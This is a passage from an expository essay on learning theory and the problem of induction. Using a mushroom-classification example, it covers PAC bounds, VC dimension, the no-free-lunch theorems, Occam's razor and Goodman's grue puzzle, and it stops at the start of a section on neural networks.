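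If no candidate is always right, she can still aim to do nearly as well as the best one. For each case, she follows a candidate chosen at random, favoring those that have made fewer mistakes. With 2²⁰ candidates and 10,000 cases, the right version of this method makes on average at most 264 more mistakes than the best candidate. This bound holds even if the right answers change over time, but it helps little when every candidate does badly, as in the coin-toss world.

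### Why choosing her own tests may not help

The learner could look for cases that would reveal mistakes rather than wait for mistakes to happen. She could find a mushroom about which her surviving candidates are evenly divided and ask the expert about it. Either answer eliminates half of the candidates. If she can always find such a mushroom, 20 questions are enough to narrow 2²⁰ candidates to one, and she will have found the right rule before she eats anything.

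But there may be no such mushroom. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI alignment, gives an example in which the candidates are one basic hypothesis and many others that each differ from it in a single case. Here, the basic hypothesis could be the white-gill rule, and each of the others could be the same rule with an exception for one of the 1,024 possible descriptions of a mushroom. If the white-gill rule is always right, each question eliminates only one rival, so the learner has to ask about all 1,024 descriptions before she can be certain that there is no exception.

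In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proves a similar result for candidates that each pick out a single item. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 descriptions is poisonous. An unhelpful expert can answer "not that one" every time she asks about a description, and his answers are consistent with every possibility she hasn't asked about. In the worst case she needs 1,023 questions, however she chooses them. With 100 features instead of ten, she would need more than 10³⁰.

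Random tests work much better here if an approximately correct rule is enough and the source doesn't change. For Taylor's candidates with 100 features, the survival bound requires only 1,479 observations at a tolerance of 5 per cent and a δ of 1 per cent. As with the platypuses, she is unlikely to miss an exception unless it is rare.

Following the majority of her candidate rules works well for Taylor too, as long as the expert keeps telling her the right answers. Most of the candidates agree with the white-gill rule about any given mushroom, so she follows that rule and makes at most one mistake, when she meets the exception. But if she stops checking with the expert and moves to a forest where half the mushrooms fit the exceptional description, she will misjudge half of them and may not find out until she eats one.

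## The assumption that the world's patterns lie within a limited set of hypotheses

A learner who stays in one wood where nothing changes can still fail to learn, because there may be no rule among her candidates that fits the mushrooms there. Valiant's learnable regularity rules this out by assuming that some member of a suitably limited set of candidates predicts well. The learner can limit the set herself, which allows her observations to expose its bad members, but whether it contains a good hypothesis depends on the world.

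### When only one of the conditions holds

Suppose the learner again considers the 2²⁰ lists of danger signs, each of which classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it shows any sign on the list. In these woods, a mushroom is poisonous if it has white gills or a ring on its stem but not both, and harmless otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, and the other 18 signs are irrelevant. This pattern is simple and has no exceptions, but no list can express it. The best list contains only white gills and rings, and it is wrong about the quarter of mushrooms that have both.

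Every list therefore has an error rate of at least 25 per cent, and by the survival bound, testing on 65 mushrooms gives her at least a 99 per cent chance of eliminating every list. In the coin-toss world, 27 mushrooms would be enough. If the test does eliminate every list, she can't tell from that result whether the mushrooms follow no pattern or a pattern that her lists can't express.

She does learn that her set is poor. An errorless list agrees with every accurate observation, so if no list survives, none was errorless. She can also estimate how far the set falls short. Suppose even the list with the fewest mistakes is wrong about 25 per cent of 922 mushrooms. If the best list in the set had a true error rate of 20 per cent or less, the chance that it would do so badly would be less than 1 per cent. Sterkenburg makes the general point that a learner can probably tell when a candidate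 set is bad from the mistakes its members make on her observations.

A learner who considers all 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings of the possible descriptions never gets this warning. Her set always contains the right labelling, so she satisfies the second condition without assuming anything about the world. But as before, whatever answers the expert gives, half of the labellings that fit them will give one label to any description she hasn't seen, and half will give it the other.

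### What "limited" means for an infinite set

Many natural sets of candidate rules are infinite. For example, the learner might consider every rule of the form "edible if it weighs between a and b grams", where a and b can be any numbers. Even so, some sets of answers fit none of these rules.

If two mushrooms weigh 10 and 20 grams, some interval contains both weights, some only the first, some only the second, and some neither. A candidate set *shatters* a group of cases if, as here, its members produce every possible combination of answers for them. Intervals cannot shatter any group of three mushrooms, because an interval that contains the lightest and heaviest weights also contains the one in between. The *VC dimension* of a candidate set is the size of the largest group it shatters, so for intervals it is 2. If a set shatters groups of every size, its dimension is infinite. The initials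 stand for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the theory around 1970.

The same definition applies to finite sets. The lists that can be drawn from 20 danger signs have a dimension of 20. They shatter a group of 20 mushrooms that each show a different single sign, because a list can include or omit each sign separately. They can't shatter 21 mushrooms, since that would take 2²¹ different lists and there are only 2²⁰.

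A finite dimension limits how many patterns of answers a set of hypotheses can produce. For 100 mushrooms of different weights, an interval can only pick out an unbroken run of weights or none at all, so intervals can produce just 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns. The number that intervals can produce grows roughly as the square of the number of mushrooms, while the number of possible patterns doubles with each added mushroom.

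The learner can't put 5,051 in place of |H| in the survival bound, because the patterns depend on which mushrooms she happens to find. The standard proof avoids this problem by using an imaginary second sample of the same size. A badly wrong rule that survived the first sample would probably make many mistakes on the second. But if she mixed the two samples and divided them in half again at random, the chance that all k mistakes would end up in the second half is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Adding up these chances over all the patterns that intervals can produce on the two samples together gives a bound for the whole infinite set. With a tolerance of 5 per cent and a δ of 1 per cent, 1,161 mushrooms are enough.

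A set of rules isn't necessarily limited just because the rules have few adjustable numbers. Sterkenburg gives the standard counterexample, a set of sine curves with only one. For mushrooms, the rule could be "edible if sin(αx) is positive", where x is the weight in kilograms and the learner can choose any α. Suppose she has three mushrooms that weigh 100, 10 and 1 grams. She can fit any combination of edible and poisonous by starting with α = π and adding 10π if the 100-gram mushroom is poisonous, 100π if the 10-gram one is, and 1,000π if the 1-gram one is. If only the 10-gram mushroom is poisonous, α is 101π. The sines of 10.1π and 0.101π are positive and the sine of 1.01π is negative, as required. The method works for any number of mushrooms if each weighs a tenth as much as the one before, so the set's dimension is infinite.

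### Which sets a learner can learn

Learning theorists call a set of candidate rules *learnable* if some method can come close to the best candidate using a number of observations that doesn't depend on their source. For any positive ε and δ, that number must be large enough for the method to choose, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate is at most ε above the best candidate's. According to the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory*, a set of rules for yes-or-no predictions is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If it is, choosing the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the observations always works. Sterkenburg explains that the number of observations needed is, up to constant factors, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension.

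A set with infinite dimension is unlearnable because it shatters groups of every finite size. If the learner plans to make m observations, the source might produce only the 2m mushrooms in one such group, all equally often. After m observations, at least m of them remain unseen, and her set contains candidates with every combination of answers for those. If coin tosses decided the right answers, she would on average be wrong about half of the unseen mushrooms, and so about at least a quarter of the group. At least one combination of right answers must therefore give her an average error rate of a quarter or more, even though one of her candidates is right about every mushroom. This holds however large m is, so making more observations doesn't help.

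This argument depends on a source that produces very many kinds of case equally often. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that the textbook theorem based on it fails if we know the source has low Rényi entropy, meaning that relatively few kinds of case make up most of its output. If ten kinds of mushroom make up 99 per cent of those in the woods, a learner can do well by memorising the right answer for each kind.

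### Too small or too rich

A learner's rule can have a high error rate because even the best rule in her set is poor, or because she has failed to find the best one. Adding rules to the set may improve the best one and cannot make it worse, but it also raises the chance that a worse rule will fit the data better by chance.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a bound for a learner who chooses the candidate from a set H that makes the fewest mistakes on m observations. On average, the chosen candidate's error rate is at most √(ln|H|/(2m)) above that of the best candidate in H. The table applies this bound to a learner with 1,000 mushrooms, using invented error rates for the best list.

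| Danger signs she considers | Error rate of the best list | Limit on the average excess | Limit on her average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 5.9 points | 35.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 8.3 points | 20.3% |
| 40 | 10% | 11.8 points | 21.8% |
| 100 | 9% | 18.6 points | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 58.9 points | 66.9% |

The set of hypotheses is too small to contain a good list if it uses only ten signs. If it uses 1,000, it contains the best list of all, but it is so large that the bound guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin.

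In practice she doesn't know how good the best list in each set is, but she can use her 1,000 mushrooms to choose a list from each of the five sets. She then compares the five chosen lists on 1,000 new mushrooms and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. Another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bounds implies that her error rate will be on average at most 2.8 percentage points higher than if she had known in advance which set to use. She still needs at least one of the five sets to contain a good list.

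### Two small sets that disagree

Keeping the set of hypotheses small makes it less likely that a wrong one will pass the tests by luck, but there are many small sets to choose from. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around as on a clock, so that 18 + 1 is 0. An unknown function assigns one of these numbers to each of them. The learner has seen that it assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what it assigns to 0.

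If she considers every possible function, about 288 quintillion fit what she has seen, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. If she considers only formulas with powers up to x³, there are 130,321 candidates. Nineteen of them fit what she has seen, and each gives a different answer for 0, so she still can't rule out any of the 19 answers.

She does better with the 361 formulas of the form a₁x + a₀. Only f(x) = x survives, and it gives the answer 0. But she could have chosen the 361 formulas of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Again only one survives, and it gives the answer 9.

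The two sets are the same size, so the survival bound is the same for both. But their survivors agree only about 4, 8 and 11, the three numbers she has already seen. If f(x) = x is correct, every formula in the cubic set is wrong about at least 16 of the 19 numbers, and six randomly drawn observations give her a 99 per cent chance of eliminating them all. If the surviving cubic is correct, six observations give her the same chance of eliminating all the straight lines. Which set still has a survivor depends on the actual pattern in the world.

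The VC dimension also gives no reason to prefer one set over the other. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner can reverse every candidate's answer for any chosen kind of case without changing the dimension. If she reverses all her rules' answers for brown-gilled mushrooms, different patterns of answers stay different, so the new set shatters the same groups as the old one. Most people would still prefer the straight lines to the cubics because the lines seem simpler, but that preference doesn't come from the size of the set.

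### The same record over all possible histories

The *no-free-lunch theorems* extend this point from candidate sets to methods of learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain them with the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from earlier bowls alone, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories over three days. The table shows how many wrong predictions three methods make in each history. All three predict a tasty bowl on the first day.

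| History | Always predict tasty | Predict the same as yesterday | Predict the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible methods makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. Whatever a method predicts on a given morning, it is right under one of the two possible outcomes and wrong under the other, so each sequence of successes and failures, such as right, wrong, right, occurs in exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average.

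The result also holds for classification. Suppose bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two possibilities for each, and the eater has tried six of the eight kinds. The other two kinds could turn out in four ways. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one of these cases, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in the remaining case.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the general form of the theorems, which he first published in the 1990s. If every possible problem is equally probable, all learning methods perform equally well on cases they haven't seen.

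### Why this doesn't contradict the survival bound

The survival bound doesn't guarantee that any of a learner's rules will survive testing, and in most of the worlds considered in the no-free-lunch theorems, none of them will.

With 20 danger signs, there are 2²⁰ possible descriptions of a mushroom. Suppose every way of labelling these descriptions "edible" or "poisonous" is a possible world, and the learner checks 40 mushrooms with different descriptions. Any given list agrees with all 40 answers in one world out of 2⁴⁰. There are 2²⁰ lists, so at least one survives in at most one world out of 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In all the others, she correctly rejects every list. If she has to make predictions anyway, she will be wrong about half of the unseen descriptions on average, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. When a list does survive, it is nearly always by luck, because very few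 of the possible labellings are close to any list.

Wolpert reconciles the results differently, by noting that his theorems count only mistakes about unseen cases, while the usual guarantees also count mistakes about cases the learner has already seen. He also criticizes many guarantees as "backwards" because they fix the right answers and average over possible samples, whereas a learner knows the sample but not the right answers.

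Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the distinction between seen and unseen cases often makes almost no difference. If cases have 40 yes-or-no features and all combinations are equally common, a learner with fewer than a million observations has seen almost none of the possible cases, so including the seen ones in her expected error rate changes it by less than about one in a million.

Their own explanation is that guarantees for choosing the candidate with the fewest mistakes only limit how much worse the learner's rule can be than the best candidate. With 2⁴⁰ candidates and a million observations, her rule's error rate is on average at most 0.4 percentage points above the best one's. If all possible worlds are equally probable, her rule is wrong about half the time, so the best candidate must on average be wrong at least 49.6 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the worst candidate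 can't be much worse than a coin toss, so none of her candidates is useful, as in the coin-toss world.

### Whether all methods are equivalent

Wolpert drew a much stronger conclusion in the 1990s, that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". His favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist sets aside part of her data, tries several learning methods on the rest, and chooses the one that predicts the set-aside part best. In anti-cross-validation, she chooses the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert argues that anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation in as many possible worlds as it does worse, if we weight each world by the size of the difference.

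Wolpert uses equal probabilities as a mathematical tool to show that a method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to. He doesn't believe that all problems are equally probable in the real world, or recommend anti-cross-validation. But he adds that defenders of cross-validation must do more than say that some problems are more probable than others, because anti-cross-validation could do better on the more probable ones.

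Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe an early reply by Rao and colleagues from 1995. Treating every classification of the unseen cases as equally likely amounts to assuming "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", like the world of coin tosses. No method can succeed in such a world, so naturally all do equally well. Rao and colleagues then conjectured that our world has strong regularities, but Wolpert can still ask how they know this.

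Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Rao and colleagues conceded too much by accepting that defenders of learning must justify an assumption about how probable different worlds are. Wolpert's claim of equivalence also rests on such an assumption, which he hasn't justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that it makes sense to speak of objective chances that the universe presents us with one learning problem rather than another.

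This seems right as an objection to the claim that all methods are equivalent. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that every method that uses only data does badly in some possible situation where another such method does well. This weaker claim requires no probabilities, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept it. It is enough to show that nobody can prove by mathematics alone that a particular method will work in our world.

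A learner can't discover which candidate set to use from her experience with earlier problems alone. Suppose she has learned the right answer for every kind of mushroom in ten woods, and in each wood some list of danger signs classified them all without error. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch result still applies when she moves to an eleventh wood, by treating each wood as a single case whose "answer" is a complete labelling of its mushrooms. Every possible labelling of the eleventh wood is compatible with what she found in the first ten, and if all combinations of labellings count equally, each is equally probable. To expect a list to work again, she has to assume that the woods resemble one another, which leads back to Hume's circle.

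The same point applies to evolution. Suppose each creature in a population faces a new question every day, its genes determine its answer to every possible question, and a wrong answer is fatal. If every combination of answers is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days will do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection can produce creatures that generalise well only if some patterns of answers are more common than others in the initial population.

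### Guarantees relative to a candidate set

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we can still justify many standard methods because these methods need a set of candidate rules as well as data. For example, a learner can't follow the instruction "choose the candidate with the fewest mistakes" without a set to choose from. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to the instruction combined with a particular set, and any such combination will fail in some worlds. But for every set of limited capacity, the instruction is guaranteed to lead to a rule nearly as good as the best in the set, given enough observations.

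The opposite instruction, "choose the candidate with the most mistakes", leads to a rule nearly as bad as the worst in the set. In some worlds it can do slightly better than the normal instruction, but with enough observations this happens only if all the candidates predict about as well as a coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore find it absurd to call the two instructions equally justified. A similar argument favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation, relative to the methods the scientist is comparing. These guarantees depend on the same-source assumption, so someone who doubts it can reject them.

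In the woods where only mushrooms with either white gills or a ring are poisonous, the guarantee holds but the result is still bad. With enough observations, a learner who chooses the list with the fewest mistakes will probably find one that misclassifies about a quarter of the mushrooms. No other list would have been much better, but she would be unwise to eat the mushrooms it classifies as safe.

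To do well, she needs a candidate set that suits these woods, which is a much smaller assumption than that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused two claims. Every inductive inference may require some assumption about the world, even if they don't all require the same one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take a similar view of machine learning, where people use what they know about a particular problem to choose a candidate set for it. Sterkenburg connects this view with a philosophical tradition that asks how to improve the beliefs we have rather than how to justify them all from nothing.

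A learner who knows that whether a mushroom is poisonous often depends on its species might consider rules that combine features instead of lists of separate signs. She would probably justify this belief by citing earlier observations, but inferring it from them also required assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that their account doesn't end this regress, and that fully justifying a learning method's conclusions would require solving the original problem of induction.

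## Simple hypotheses and Goodman's "grue"

A learner who knows little about her woods still has to limit which rules she considers, and she might choose only simple ones. *Occam's razor* is the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits our observations. If a simple rule is one with a short description, learning theory seems to support this principle, because there are few short descriptions.

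### What a short description guarantees

Suppose she writes each rule as a string of zeros and ones, in a language she has chosen in advance. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits and 2ᴷ of K bits, so the language can express at most 2ᴷ rules in K bits. Putting 2ᴷ for the number of candidates in the survival bound and solving for ε gives a limit that holds, except with probability δ, for every K-bit rule that survives m observations:

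Error rate ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

With δ at 1 per cent, the limits are:

| Length of the rule | After 10,000 observations | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 bits | 7% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 bits | 69% | 0.7% |

A limit of 69 per cent on the error rate is useless, since a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. She could use 10,000 bits to write down the expert's answers for all 10,000 mushrooms, one bit each. A rule must be much shorter than the list of answers it reproduces to have a good guarantee.

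The formula assumes that she chooses K before she sees the data. If she wants to consider rules of every length, she can divide the permitted risk δ among the lengths, for instance by giving length K the share 1/(K(K + 1)), because these shares add up to 1. For a 100-bit rule and 10,000 observations, this raises the limit only from 0.74 to 0.83 per cent.

Sterkenburg uses a general version of this method to justify *regularization*, the machine learning practice of accepting a slightly worse fit in exchange for a simpler rule. Suppose a 100-bit rule misclassifies 2 per cent of the learner's 10,000 mushrooms and a 1,000-bit rule misclassifies 1 per cent. Using the bound for rules that make some mistakes, and the same shares of δ, she can conclude that the short rule's true error rate is at most 8.4 per cent and the long rule's at most 19.9 per cent. The short rule has the better guarantee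 until she has about 1.5 million mushrooms.

For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one that fits seems to require an infeasible amount of computing. Blumer and colleagues (1987) proved in *Occam's razor* that a feasible method for finding a nearly shortest rule is enough for learning in Valiant's sense. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that the rule may even get longer as observations accumulate, as long as its length grows more slowly than the number of observations. If a method always finds a rule of at most 100√m bits after m observations, the limit on the rule's error rate is useless at 10,000 observations, but it falls to 7 per cent at a million and 0.7 per cent at 100 million.

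A short description limits the number of candidate hypotheses, but finding the right one can still be infeasible. Cryptographers use functions that depend on a short secret key and whose outputs, they believe, no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. A 256-bit key allows only 2²⁵⁶ candidates, and about 3,600 observations would be enough to eliminate, with 99 per cent probability, all those with an error rate above 5 per cent. But Aaronson points out that a learner who could find the surviving candidate would have broken the cipher.

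### Whether complicated rules earn the same guarantee

Blumer and colleagues, quoted by Sterkenburg, wrote that Occam's razor yields hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". Aaronson says that the theorem comes closer than one might have expected to justifying the razor mathematically, at least if "simpler" means "shorter". "Simpler" might also mean, for instance, that a hypothesis assumes fewer kinds of thing, and the theorem does not address that sense.

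The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already explained in 1978 why results of this kind don't favour simple hypotheses as such. He proved similar results and remarked that the role of simplicity in them was "only incidental", because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) gives an example in which long rules get a strong guarantee. All possible rules are numbered, with the short ones first. A learner with 10,000 observations considers only the rules whose number has the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no greater than 10,000. There are 1,229 such primes, so if one of these rules survives, its error rate is at most 0.12 per cent, with δ at 1 per cent. That is a better guarantee than a 100-bit rule gets, yet nearly all of these rules are enormously long. For p = 7, the rule's number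 already has almost 700,000 digits.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, turned the objection into a theorem. The theorem closely resembles Blumer and colleagues', but it concerns a method that considers only the most complex hypotheses. Herrmann argues that if their theorem justifies Occam's razor, then this one justifies an "Anti-Occam's Razor", a preference for complicated hypotheses.

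Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, because a language may allow ever longer descriptions. Shalizi thinks this is unfair to Herrmann. Which hypotheses count as most complex depends on the language, but so does which count as simplest. In any case, Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't think their reply rescues Occam's razor, since they agree that the guarantee comes from the number of candidates.

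More importantly, a small set of complicated rules picked without any knowledge of mushrooms will almost certainly contain no good rule, so probably none will survive testing. A learner who prefers short rules can instead try them in order of length, and will eventually reach the right rule if her language can express it.

But as Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge, length isn't the only scale she could use. She could list all the rules in any order, however bizarre. If she divides δ suitably among them, the millionth rule on her list gets about the same guarantee as a rule with a 20-bit description, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Ordering rules by length works better than a bizarre order only if the right rule tends to come earlier, and that requires the world's patterns to tend to have short descriptions in her language. Counting descriptions can't show that they do, or as Pearl put it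 more bluntly, "No logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility."

Sterkenburg defends a more modest version of Occam's razor, which applies to sets of hypotheses. A learner who wants a strong guarantee has to keep her set of candidates simple, in the sense of low capacity, whether or not the world is simple. But she can't make the set as simple as possible, because it would then have only one member and leave her nothing to learn.

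He also suggests why a preference for simple hypotheses might often seem to work. When scientists fit curves to data, they usually try straight lines, which have lower capacity as a set, before parabolas. In such cases, the hypotheses that people find simple belong to small sets. But a small set can also consist entirely of complicated curves, so this does not justify the preference.

### Emeralds that are green until 2030

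Counting descriptions also requires a language to write them in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much can depend on the choice of language. He presented his puzzle in lectures in London in 1953, which became part of the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. In the version Aaronson uses, every emerald examined so far has been green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are green before 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. The puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to be green in 2031.

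The obvious answer is that the second hypothesis is more complicated. But suppose people spoke a language without the words "green" and "blue". Instead they have *grue*, which means green before 2030 and blue from then on, and *bleen*, which means blue before 2030 and green from then on. For them, the second hypothesis is the simpler one:

| | In our language | In theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis that predicts green in 2031 | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen from then on |
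| Hypothesis that predicts blue in 2031 | All emeralds are green before 2030 and blue from then on | All emeralds are grue |

(Under Goodman's own definition, a thing is grue if someone examines it before the date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. No emerald then has to change colour, but the puzzle is the same.)

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman used the puzzle against Hume, who thought that habit makes us expect past regularities to continue. Goodman objected that some regularities create no such expectation. For example, every word his audience had heard so far came before the last sentence of the lecture, but he hoped that nobody expected the same of every word still to come. He argued that saying good predictions follow past regularities is pointless unless we can say which regularities, because "you can find them anywhere".

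The survival bound does not assume that the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to be true. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, write that learning theory answers Goodman by making this assumption, known as Occam's razor, and many people who use the theory may think this way. But the assumption would not be enough to answer Goodman, because speakers of the other language could also apply Occam's razor and expect blue emeralds.

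### Whether translation costs too little to matter

Aaronson doesn't claim to solve the puzzle, but he thinks complexity theory makes it less worrying. He imagines a programming language that has no multiplication, only the strange function 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer would use this function to define multiplication once, and then forget about the function. People who have only "grue" and "bleen" could likewise define "green" once and use the word from then on. The definition adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less and less as hypotheses become longer.

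Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 100 bits to state in our language, and that the grue hypothesis, that they turn blue in 2030, takes 200 bits more. With 10,000 observations and δ at 1 per cent, the limit on the error rate is 0.7 per cent for the green hypothesis and 2.1 per cent for the grue one. The extra 200 bits raise the limit by only 1.4 percentage points, or 0.014 points with a million observations.

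These numbers support Aaronson's claim that the choice between two such languages makes little difference to the guarantees. For the same reason, they show that length does not rule out the grue hypothesis. Most people would be satisfied with a limit of 2.1 per cent, and more emeralds would lower it as far as they like, but the two hypotheses would still make opposite predictions for 2031.

Aaronson's argument is related to the *invariance theorem* for *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. According to the theorem, changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters the complexity of any sequence by at most a constant that depends only on the two languages. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that this constant can matter. The difference per symbol shrinks toward zero if we choose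 two languages first and then study longer and longer sequences, but if we start with a particular sequence, we can find two languages in which its complexity differs by as much as we like.

For example, the mushroom learner could invent a language in which "0" stands for her whole 10,000-bit list of the expert's answers. Every other description gets a "1" added to the front, so it is only one bit longer than before. Because the list's description is now one bit long, the formula would limit the list's error rate to 0.05 per cent instead of 69 per cent.

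This guarantee doesn't apply to her, because she chose the language after seeing the answers. The bound holds only if the language, like the candidate set, is chosen in advance. This condition excludes the one-bit list but not grue, since people could have had the word "grue" before anyone saw an emerald.

### Whether the date breaks the same-source assumption

If the learner's candidates include both the grue and green hypotheses, the bound seems to lead to a contradiction. Both hypotheses have passed tests on 10,000 emeralds, so both should have error rates of at most about 2 per cent. But from 2030 on they disagree about every emerald, so at least one must be wrong at least half the time.

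The bound covers only cases from the source that supplied the observations, and that source has produced no emeralds from 2030 or later. Suppose the learner could draw emeralds at random from both periods, with 5 per cent of them from the later one, and all of them were green. The grue hypothesis would then have an error rate of 5 per cent, and by the earlier calculation, 90 emeralds would give her more than a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. But she can't sample emeralds from the future. When 2030 comes, a single green emerald will refute the hypothesis, but it won't refute a similar hypothesis about 2040.

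So anyone who uses tests made before 2030 to apply the bound to emeralds in 2031 has assumed that the source will stay the same. This removes any contradiction from the theorem, but it doesn't support the green hypothesis, which has also been tested only before 2030.

The assumption that the source will probably stay the same does not favour green over grue, because what counts as staying the same depends on the terms people use. For us, the source stays the same if 100 per cent of emeralds continue to be green. For people who think in terms of grue, it stays the same if 100 per cent continue to be grue, which means that emeralds turn blue in 2030. Each group would describe the other's unchanging source as one that changes.

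*Goodman's Paradox* argues that replacing independence with exchangeability, the assumption that the order of observations doesn't matter, provides no better reason to prefer green to grue. This is because if the order doesn't matter when we record emeralds as green or blue, it generally does matter when we record them as grue or bleen, and vice versa. VC dimension has a similar limitation. Sterkenburg notes that a candidate set's capacity doesn't depend on how we describe the hypotheses, but the choice of language matters again once we redescribe the cases.

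Another reply is that good hypotheses shouldn't mention particular dates. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists the reference to time among the things that might be wrong with "grue". Goodman answers that for people who start with "grue" and "bleen", "green" refers to a date. Even in our own language, a ban on dates would exclude some true hypotheses. Swedish drivers kept to the left until 3 September 1967 and have kept to the right since. "Left before that date, right from then on" has the same form as the grue hypothesis, and in 1966 anyone in Sweden who had heard about the planned change had good reason to believe it.

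*Goodman's Paradox* also considers imaginary cases in which it would be reasonable to expect things to stay grue rather than green, and concludes that background knowledge plays an essential part. In the Swedish case, people knew that a government had ordered the change and could enforce it. We know of nothing that would turn emeralds blue in 2030. Their colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium, so they would turn blue only if these elements absorbed light differently or the composition of emeralds changed.

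Most people would probably reject the grue hypothesis because emeralds get their green color from chromium, and we know how chromium absorbs light. This is a good reason only if we have already rejected similar hypotheses about chemistry, because every observation of chromium so far also fits the hypothesis that it will start to absorb light differently in 2030.

### Goodman's own answer

Goodman thought we should choose between such hypotheses by looking at how people have used words. "Green" is better *entrenched* than "grue" because people have used it far more often to make predictions about new cases. A hypothesis is *projectible*, or fit to be extended to new cases, if some observations support it, none contradict it, some cases remain untested, and every rival that also meets these three conditions is overridden. The green and grue hypotheses both meet the first three conditions. Since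 "green" is better entrenched, the green hypothesis overrides the grue one, and only the green one is projectible.

This rule matches what people do and, unlike a comparison of lengths, gives a definite result. But it would give the opposite result for people who had always used "grue". The rule might also seem to count against every new scientific term, although Goodman allows a new term to inherit entrenchment from related older ones.

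It is harder to explain why entrenchment should have anything to do with what will happen. The past success of predictions using words like "green" can't explain it, because every successful prediction that an emerald would be green before 2030 would have been just as successful with "grue", so the two words' histories differ only in how we have used them.

Goodman would probably reject the question. In his view, we justify rules of inference by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences we accept, and we justify those inferences by their agreement with the rules. This is circular, but he thinks logic has no better justification. He says that once we have distinguished the predictions we count as valid from those we don't, we can stop worrying about "spurious questions about induction". That may be a fair account of what we mean by a valid prediction, but it is less help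 to someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, who wants to know whether the predictions we count as valid are likely to be true.

### Why some vocabularies suit the world

Our eyes respond to the wavelength of light, so we can tell whether an emerald is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue we also need to know the date. This explains how we came to have a word for green and none for grue. It doesn't show that emeralds will stay green, because the claim that eyes and light will work the same way after 2030 has grue-like alternatives of its own.

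Other philosophers say that green is a natural property and grue is not, meaning roughly that green things really resemble each other. If they are right, one vocabulary is in fact better, whatever anyone's habits of speech. But a learner would still need some way to find out which properties are natural, and all her observations before 2030 fit both vocabularies.

Aaronson says that concepts like grue go "against the grain of the world". He thinks there is still a real philosophical problem about why green goes with the grain and grue doesn't, but that it concerns the world more than our concepts, so we shouldn't expect to solve it by analysing language. A similar question comes up in machine learning. Neural networks tend to learn rules with short descriptions, and they do poorly on the vast majority of possible rules, which have no short description. Yet they succeed on real problems, so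 Keinath-Esmail and Louis ask, "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

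## What the success of neural networks shows about regularity in the world

Neural networks often predict well even though the survival bound guarantees almost nothing about them. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters to reduce the network's mistakes on a set of examples. Each setting of the parameters is a hypothesis, and a large network has so many settings that some of them fit almost any answers to the examples. Surviving the training examples is therefore no evidence that a hypothesis is good, and its success on new cases needs another explanation.

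### The same networks with true and random labels

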